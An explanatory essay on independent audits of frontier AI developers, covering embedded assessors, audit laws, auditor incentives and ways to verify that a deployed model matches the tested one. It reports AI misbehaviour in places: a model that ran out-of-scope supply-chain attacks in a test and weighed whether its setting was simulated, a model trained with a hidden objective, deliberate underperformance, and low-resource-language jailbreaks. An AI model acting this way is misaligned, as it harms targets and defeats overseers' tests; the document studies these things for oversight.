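On 18 September, the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter on what embedded assessors need. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to use several assessors with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. The assessors should have no significant commercial business with AI developers, and their pay should never depend on their findings. They also need protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

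The letter's other demands concern access and publication, where Apollo and Transluce accepted less.

| Term | The open letter | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Agreed models, periods and questions | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Interviews | Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Authorised staff whom OpenAI selects | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance |
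| Redaction | Time-limited, and only to protect critical interests | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit on publishing | None | Staff remarks need an attestation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |

Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later his organisation accepted terms that it openly describes as "not comparable" to employee-level access. This was defensible, because Transluce can use the pilot to learn what to ask for next time. But the arrangement also gives OpenAI some influence over Transluce. Although OpenAI has no fee to withhold, it will decide how much Transluce can see in the larger assessment planned for 2027. METR has already described how the need for good relations shaped its own report.

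The forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations. Its early uses include METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, according to the letter, and Transluce will use it to document its own conditions. The standard will make assessments easier to compare but will not by itself give anyone more access, since an assessor can accurately record that the developer refused a request.

OpenAI better meets the demand for variety, with four assessors working on different questions. Anthropic had promised broader access but initially named only one assessor, Accenture, which has the clearest commercial conflict because a harsh report on Claude could hurt its own sales. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff on Claude. Accenture also sells a security product that runs on Claude, and it expects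 its work with AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double in a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

Accenture would therefore fail the letter's test of commercial independence. Direct payment by Anthropic would not automatically fail it, because the letter forbids only payment that depends on the findings, though experiments on auditors suggest that the source of the money matters too. In the Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic explains that the work is too urgent to wait and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic also says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, whatever its assessors do.

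David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that companies give it access and tokens for its assessments. Such help is hard to avoid when only the developer has the model. It creates a smaller conflict of interest than Accenture's, but an assessor that needs a developer's goodwill is never wholly independent of that developer.

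### Is this what OpenAI promised?

OpenAI's agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list. Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

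Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident and has since left the company. He argued that OpenAI was treating its assessors like contractors hired for specific tasks, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which largely retells NPR's story. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, complained that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and often approves their team members. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are ordinary reasons to reject someone, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer rejected a person for being too critical.

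OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI has answered part of the criticism. Apollo and METR will see far more than testers saw in 2025, and OpenAI had more assessors at work on more questions than Anthropic had announced in September. But the lack of an industry standard does not explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised.

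The approved list matters because assessors rarely know whom they should ask. Suppose 5 of Larkfield's 100 researchers know that its cyber test was too small. An assessor who interviewed 20 researchers at random would have about a 68% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If Larkfield chose the 20 and left out those five, even innocently, the chance would be zero. The right to request more names helps only an assessor who already suspects something.

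Even assessors with the same access as employees would have the same trouble predicting how a model will behave. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings.

Developers also have reason to worry that assessors could carry secrets to competitors, since Apollo wants to work with several developers and Accenture already does. But a developer can protect its secrets without choosing what assessors look at. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitors, the researchers worked under escort on the company's devices and still found serious flaws. Larkfield could similarly let assessors search its internal messages on site but forbid them to take copies. It would lose little secrecy, and its assessors could find the researchers who knew about the harness without having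 to guess their names.

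## What makes an outside auditor's finding trustworthy?

An outside auditor's finding deserves trust if the auditor could see enough to check the claim, knew enough to judge it, and had nothing to gain from a favourable answer. The agreements for embedded assessors mostly cover what the assessors may see and publish. But an auditor with excellent access can still overlook a badly designed test, or notice it and keep quiet because the developer decides every year whether to renew the contract.

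### Depth of access

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on how access affects an audit. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and gave four teams three days to identify it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the objective. This experiment, with one model and four teams, is weak evidence about audits in general, but many outside testers have had roughly the same access as the fourth team.

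Brundage and colleagues grade the depth of an audit using four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that would withstand deception by the developer.

At AAL-1, the auditor studies a particular system for a limited period and depends heavily on what the company supplies. Larkfield's auditor could re-run the cyber test with a larger token budget and report a new score, but it would have to take Larkfield's word that it had received the version customers use and that nobody in the group had a better harness. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.

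An AAL-2 audit covers the company as well as its models. The auditor sees more confidential material and relies less on the company's statements. Larkfield's auditor would probably learn of the British harness from internal test records or staff interviews. It could then judge whether Larkfield's testing is likely to catch a dangerous model, though it would still have to assume the records were genuine and complete. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

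AAL-3 would cover all relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions. An auditor might compare Larkfield's list of training runs with its computing records to see whether the list omitted a model. The auditor would still have to trust that nobody had gone to great lengths to deceive it. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter, so it would have to be able to detect forged logs or hidden computers. Brundage and colleagues do not think either level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and they want the leading developers to start pilots.

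By this measure, Transluce's pilot at OpenAI looks like AAL-1, because it covers a handful of models and selected tests. Apollo's access to training data and staff comes closer to AAL-2, but only for one kind of risk.

A finding also loses value as the model changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, review the company again after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts with software. Under the automatic-lapse rule, Larkfield's "nine tasks out of fifty" would have lapsed as soon as the company resumed training.

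Access is of little use if the evidence no longer exists. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made while the work is going on. If Larkfield's contractor deletes its logs after three months, an auditor who arrives in the autumn cannot reconstruct a test from March, whatever access the contract grants.

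### Competence and California's two new laws

AI auditors have no equivalent of the licence that a company can check when hiring an accountant. On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that partly address this.

The first is SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to prepare, by 1 January 2028, a procedure for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is an auditor that has shown expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing appropriate measurements. Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must also write rules for suspending or removing an IVO, taking into account factors such as conflicts of interest, false statements, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses.

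Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an applicant has people with enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates if the payment is not contingent on the result, but it may not depend on them or their affiliates for its operations or management. The EU's Code of Practice also forbids financial dependence, while SB 813 requires only that financial relationships do not affect the IVO's judgement. An auditor that earned 80% of its income from Larkfield might therefore qualify in California if it could persuade the agency that this income did not affect its judgement.

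Developers don't have to use an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. A developer might still use one because an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards for assessing models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, the agency instead convenes working groups to help identify standards. These groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

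The second law, AB 1405, is compulsory but requires less evidence of auditors' skill. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law. That presumably includes an audit of whether Larkfield follows its published safety framework, but probably not a test of whether its model can hack a network. Some of the most important outside assessors may therefore never have to register.

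To register in California, an auditor supplies its name, its certifications, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Nobody examines the applicant before registration, and the auditor itself must make sure that its team has the necessary knowledge. Anyone can report misconduct, so California relies mostly on complaints to find incompetent auditors. This works badly when the client is happy with a weak audit and the public cannot see the audit.

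AB 1405 has stronger rules on what the auditor must write down. The report must state its scope, the evidence for its results, and any material gaps in the information or access the auditor received. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. A reader can then tell whether an auditor found no problem or was unable to look for one. However, AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the client, so other readers depend on the company to share it.

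The law also keeps auditors from judging their own work. A firm that built Larkfield's monitoring system could not audit it, and no firm could assign an auditor who had worked at Larkfield on the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months. The law is looser about auditors who later go to work for the client. An early version of the bill barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit, but the final text forbids job talks only while the audit is under way. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions. The wait after an audit is justified because an auditor who hopes for a job at a rich laboratory can start favoring it long before any job talks begin.

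The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its requirements on independence, competence and reporting if they follow their profession's own rules, and complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy. The profession's rules are old and well tested, but they were not written to establish whether someone can recognise a model that is deliberately underperforming.

### The federal proposals

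The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of outside check. "Large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million, would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. This audit closely resembles the Illinois one. "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO.

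The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough. A compliance auditor would apply Larkfield's threshold of fifteen hacking tasks as written, but an IVO could say that fifteen is too high. It would base its decision on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test leaves a great deal of room for judgement, which makes the IVO's competence even more important.

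The bill would give IVOs much of what outside assessors lack today:

- They could demand unredacted records, systems and interviews, and would have to report any material limit on their access.
- They would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same moment, so the developer could not soften the text first.
- If new information overturned an earlier finding, they would have seven days to say so.
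- They would examine models that only the developer's staff use.
- If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist but would remain fully responsible for it. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the bill would shield IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so a careless IVO would mainly risk losing its licence.

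The duty to hire an IVO would begin no earlier than a year after the government first licensed one with room for a client. If no organisation was good enough to license, the duty would never start. This condition is sensible because a compulsory audit by an incompetent auditor helps nobody, but the shortage of experts could postpone the strongest part of the law indefinitely.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broad draft that covers transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and IVOs, and would restrict state laws for three years. In July the two sponsors introduced one part of it as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced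 in House*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier audits, and names the Illinois law among its targets.

Neither proposal is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two committees on 23 July, with no further step by September. Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for rules on frontier models, but calls the scope and timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants independent audits before a model's release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell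 Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

| Measure | What it checks | Who must use it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | An auditor's expertise and independence | Nobody | Signed; procedure due by January 2028 |
| AB 1405 | That auditors register, disclose their methods and avoid conflicts | Anyone selling audits of compliance with California law | Signed; register due by January 2029 |
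| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Whether a developer follows its own framework | Large developers | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | Very large developers | In committee |

Under all four measures, the company under examination chooses its own auditor.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee.

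The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year trial of a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator and 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
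- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, which favored the plants. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

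Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They apparently expected the regulator to act on an honest report.

Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year. They reported more truthfully when the pool paid them but kept misreporting figures when the plant paid them. They already knew how to take accurate readings, so better training would not have helped.

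### Would it work for AI?

The economists introduced their changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They also fit AI unequally well.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors. Gujarat had enough firms to divide hundreds of plants among them. If only four organisations can audit a frontier developer, and one sells Larkfield's products and another has no cyber specialists, the draw is between the remaining two. Larkfield will be assigned each of them again within a few years, so an auditor could still want to stay on good terms with it. Random assignment would at least stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of the four.

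Repeat measurements are harder to apply to AI. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar figures, but two competent testers can get very different scores from the same model because they chose different harnesses or budgets, so a mismatch would not prove that the first auditor had lied. A supervisor could still re-run a test under the recorded conditions, or read a random sample of transcripts to check whether the auditor had counted correctly. Judgements about a company's safety culture would need a second opinion from another auditor, though auditors who share methods may also share mistakes.

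Of the Gujarat reforms, central payment is the easiest to apply to AI, where it is arguably needed more. If all clients pay equal fees, an auditor with five AI clients loses 20% of its income when one leaves, compared with 1% for an auditor with a hundred factories. The other four AI clients will probably also hear why that client left.

In a pooled fund, five developers might each pay $20 million a year to a public body, which would appoint an auditor for each of them and agree the fee before work begins. The body would spend $18 million on each audit and keep $10 million for repeat checks. Each developer would pay the same whether its audit went well or badly, and an auditor would lose nothing by writing a harsh report. Contributions could instead depend on revenue or computing power, so that smaller developers paid less.

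The pooled fund would also need protection. If the developers' trade association ran it, auditors would learn to please the association. A legislature could cut the money after a report embarrassed a favoured company. And developers would still control access to their models, which is why METR worried about keeping their goodwill even though no developer paid it. Pooled funding works properly only with a legal right of access like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

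None of the four American measures creates such a fund. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and Anthropic accepts that pooled or government money should eventually replace its own payments to assessors. Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could do the repeat checking even if developers kept paying for their own audits.

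The Gujarat plants cut their pollution because accurate readings exposed breaches of a legal limit that false readings had hidden. AI law has few such limits. An honest auditor may report that Larkfield's model solves sixteen hacking tasks, but no American law limits how many it may solve. Fixing the auditor's incentives would improve the information, but a regulator would still need a legal basis for acting on it.

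### When Boeing's staff acted for the regulator

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on people who have excellent access and expertise but work for the company they are checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design in the United States, but it lets some manufacturers' employees do much of this work on its behalf. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff supervised a unit of about 1,500 people who did this work.

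The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings set it off repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the certification in 2019. It found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and information about it reached the FAA in fragments. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA.

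According to the House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

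These Boeing employees had better access than any embedded assessor at OpenAI, and few outsiders could have matched their knowledge of the aircraft. The FAA gained little from that access or knowledge because Boeing paid them and decided their promotions, a problem that deeper access would not have solved.

Delegating the checks also left the FAA less able to notice problems. By the time MCAS became dangerous, the people who understood it worked for Boeing. An AI regulator that leaves all technical work to IVOs could end up in the same position. To avoid that, it would need enough specialists of its own to recognise from a report that a test was too easy.

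Two of Boeing's technical pilots also deceived the FAA about MCAS, as the company admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department for more than $2.5 billion. An AAL-2 auditor, who has to assume that the records are complete, might have missed that deception too.

The FAA had practical reasons to delegate. Its acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Congress kept the system after the crashes, but a December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and penalises managers who interfere with them.

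No frontier AI law lets a developer's staff certify a model for the regulator. The EU comes closest by allowing a subsidiary, as authorised representative, to verify its parent's compliance. The Boeing employees' silence suggests that such verification is likely to be unreliable.

### The case against heavy audits

Audits cost money, and a rule that a large company can afford to follow may keep a smaller rival out of the market. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) cites a paper warning of capture and "regulatory moats", which Bogen co-wrote for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act will not reassure people who fear that large companies want such moats.

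The bill's spending thresholds address much of the concern about cost. For a developer that has just spent $1 billion, a $10 million audit would add 1%. The public expense also looks modest. The state agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). An audit that delayed a release could cost a developer more than the fees, but the audits in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act run on their own timetable and do not have to finish before a model goes on sale.

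Leaks are a more serious worry. Every auditor with access to a model's weights gives spies another person to bribe or hack, and an auditor that serves several developers holds the secrets of all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, on the developer's premises, or having an AI system analyse it and pass on only the conclusions. These methods reduce the risk but weaken the audit somewhat. For example, an auditor who relies on an AI summary has to trust that it is accurate. The FRONTIER Act strikes a reasonable balance for its IVOs, since the developer's security rules must be narrow and the report must describe any material limits they placed on the audit.

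Some critics fear that audits will make people feel safer than they are. The Gujarat case supports this concern, because a regulator who believed the old audit reports would have thought that nearly every plant was within the dust limit. Bogen accepts outside testing but argues that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Brundage and colleagues would label each audit with its assurance level, so that nobody mistakes a brief look at one system for a thorough inspection of the company. The labels would help regulators and insurers, who have reason to learn what they mean. But ordinary customers may see only that the model "passed an independent audit", much as Larkfield's customers saw only that it had passed a cyber test.

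The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models for up to 60 days before release. That would solve the clearance problem, but the agency would recruit from the same few specialists, and the bill lets a developer release its model if the government misses its deadline.

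The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, replies that a market of licensed verifiers would attract former AI engineers, insurance veterans and staff from government safety institutes. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. Higher pay and steady demand would probably bring more people into the field. But Gujarat had a market of private auditors too, and they competed by giving factories the findings they wanted. More auditors will help only if somebody other than the developer chooses them, or at least checks their work.

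## How can anyone tell that the tested model is the one deployed?

Even an honest and skilled auditor can test only the copy of a model that the developer supplies. Customers may use a different copy, with different filters and tools, under the same product name. Records, statistical tests, protected hardware and cryptographic proofs can help link the tested model to the deployed one, but researchers have demonstrated the strongest methods mostly on small models.

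### What a test result belongs to

A test result applies to one checkpoint, one safeguard configuration and one way of running the model. Larkfield, the made-up developer, got its passing cyber score from a March checkpoint, with the contractor's harness and a small token budget. A different checkpoint, harness, token budget or set of filters could have changed the score.

A product name does not identify a checkpoint, because a developer can update a model without renaming it. OpenAI notes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the scores it published at launch for earlier models are for the versions it tested then. Its comparisons of those models with Astra may use later versions.

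Safeguards can differ between customers, even between colleagues, so the statement "Astra refuses to write exploits" could be mostly true for one user and false for another. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit, a program that demonstrates a security flaw. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's setting for vetted security professionals, it completed 92%. Individual members who have not turned on extra account security get standard access, and accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk get stricter refusals.

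Safeguards can also vary by interface and jurisdiction. OpenAI monitors Astra for signs that it is acting outside the user's instructions, but not in the Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. OpenAI is restricting access to Astra's cyber capabilities in what it calls high-risk jurisdictions.

Safeguards may also work better in some languages than in others. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. An attacker who tried several of these languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but a test in English is still weak evidence about how well they work in other languages.

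The company that hosts a model can also change it. *Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had publicly released. The answers from 11 of the services differed statistically from those of the released weights.

Finally, a tester can get a different score from an unchanged model by running it differently. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

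### What the British test of Astra shows

Before OpenAI released Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether it would attack targets outside the permitted scope of a fully simulated cyber exercise. The institute switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. Of the two older models in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 never did.

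These figures are good evidence that the pre-release Astra did this more often than the two older models in the same simulations. The AI Security Institute claims no more than that in its one-line summary. The figures are also a warning about what might happen if the classifiers failed.

The institute's test results do not give a rate for the public version. OpenAI may have changed the model between the test and the release, and the public version has classifiers and a monitor that can stop the model. The institute also built the scenarios around failures in earlier incidents, so they are much harder than ordinary use.

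Small changes to the test had a large effect. OpenAI reports a result of 60 out of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, the result fell to 2 out of 500 (0.4%). Neither OpenAI's account nor Help Net Security's explains why the 12% differs from the 29.2%. The institute may have used a different checkpoint, revised the test or counted differently, and readers can't tell which without a record of the exact conditions.

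Astra also often considered that its environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would act against real targets. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card.

On 1 December the institute published a test of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into a well-defended simulated company network in all 12 attempts, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported. The institute had again disabled the safeguards. The network had no human defenders, and a router mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş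 siber testini beş saatte* reported OpenAI's response that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

Testing without safeguards measures the underlying model, so the developer also needs a test with the safeguards on. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, ran one on Astra's biological safeguards. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Those percentages apply to the configuration SecureBio received, so someone still has to show that customers get the same one.

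### Version records and hashes

The simplest check is to record exactly what the tester used and compare it with what the developer deploys. A useful record lists the checkpoint, the filters and their settings, the standing instructions to the model, its tools, the harness and the token budget.

A hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, makes such a record precise. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the hash. SHA-256, a common method, reduces a file of any size to 64 characters. Nobody can reconstruct the model from its hash, so the developer can safely publish the hash.

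Larkfield's contractor would hash the weights before testing them and put the result in its report. Larkfield's servers would hash the weights again before offering the model to customers, and an auditor would compare the two hashes. In the original example, they would have differed, because Larkfield trained the model for two more months after the test. Hashing the filters and instructions as well would reveal that Larkfield Ireland sells a different configuration.

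Hashing a model's weights takes little time. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. A server that reads one gigabyte per second can hash it in about 17 minutes.

A hash is useful only if someone calculates it on the machine running the model. Many testers can use a model only through the developer's interface and never hold its weights. Larkfield could give such a tester the hash of one checkpoint while running another. Unless an outsider can inspect the servers, a published hash is only as reliable as the developer's written attestation.

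A hash can also raise a false alarm, because a mismatch shows that the model changed but not whether the change matters. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory and money. The quantised copy may behave almost identically, but its hash will be completely different.

### Comparing the answers

An assessor who cannot inspect the servers can compare the live service's answers with the tested model's, an approach called model equality testing. This requires a set of prompts, access to the live service, and either a trusted copy of the tested model or a large store of its answers.

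The assessor puts each prompt to both versions several times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. One common method then measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token. The assessor averages this similarity within each version's answers and between the two versions, and calculates:

distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

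Suppose two answers from the tested model match at 40 positions on average, and so do two answers from the live service. If an answer from the tested model and one from the live service also match at 40 positions on average, the distance between the two groups is 40 + 40 − 80 = 0. If they match at only 30, the distance is 40 + 40 − 60 = 20. The assessor then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times to see how large a distance chance alone produces. The result is a probability, which does not prove that the two models are the same.

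Gao and colleagues found that a test of this kind detected a range of changes with a median success rate of 77.4%. It used only about ten answers per prompt, so any assessor with a customer account could afford to run it. Gao and colleagues also published a million model answers to help others develop better tests.

Later work was less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the method on small models that a provider had quantised. The method detected the change less than 20% of the time and usually about 5%, which is no better than chance for a test that allows 5% false alarms. A provider can also make the change harder to detect by sending only some requests to the changed model. The method can raise false alarms too, because two services running the same weights on different software can give noticeably different answers.

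### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose Larkfield changes its model, and the new version answers 2% of prompts in a detectably different way. Each prompt has a 98% chance of not revealing the change. If an assessor sends 150 independent prompts, the chance that none reveals it is 0.98^150, or about 5%.

| Share of prompts the change affects | Chance that 150 prompts miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
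|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 149 |
| 1% | 22% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 86% | 2,995 |

This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The assessor draws the prompts at random from the same mix for which the 2% is correct. A hundred and fifty variations on one question would tell the assessor little more than a single prompt.
- The assessor recognises every difference, and an unchanged model never produces one.
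- Larkfield cannot recognise the assessor and give it the old model.
- Every request goes to the changed model.

If only half the requests went to the changed model, the share of prompts showing a difference would fall to 1%, and the chance of missing the change would rise from 5% to 22%. The least realistic assumption is that an unchanged model never gives unusual answers. If the tested model gives an unusual answer to 1% of prompts, an assessor has a 78% chance of seeing at least one among 150 prompts even when nothing has changed. The assessor would then have to compare how often the tested and deployed models give unusual answers, which takes many more prompts.

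Random prompts are also a poor way to find the most dangerous changes. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in a million would pass nearly any test of this size. An assessor who suspects that Larkfield has weakened its cyber filters should send cyber prompts, which are far more likely to show the difference.

### Testing inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to read or alter. The processor computes a cryptographic hash of the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. This process, called hardware attestation, lets someone elsewhere check which software is running.

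Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to link a test result to the model that customers receive. If Larkfield and its contractor used their method, it would work as follows:

1. The sealed area starts, and both companies check its signed measurement against a published version of the software.
2. Larkfield sends in its encrypted weights, and the contractor sends in its encrypted test. Neither company can see the other's secrets.
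3. The software hashes the weights and the test, runs the test, and produces a score with a signed statement linking the score to both hashes.
4. It publishes the statement in a public log.
5. When Larkfield later serves customers, it loads the model into another sealed area, which refuses to run weights with a different hash.
6. Each customer receives a signed statement with the answer, showing that it came from the model with the published score.

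The customer no longer has to trust Larkfield about which weights are running. Larkfield also cannot read the test questions and train its model on them.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model and three standard tests of 500 prompts each. They reported that it cost 21.7 times as much as using an ordinary graphics processor, but that ratio seems to be for an unprotected general-purpose processor. Their prices were $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the protected version and $0.12 for the graphics processor, a ratio of about 48. The protected version was also about 110 times slower, at 1.84 tokens per second.

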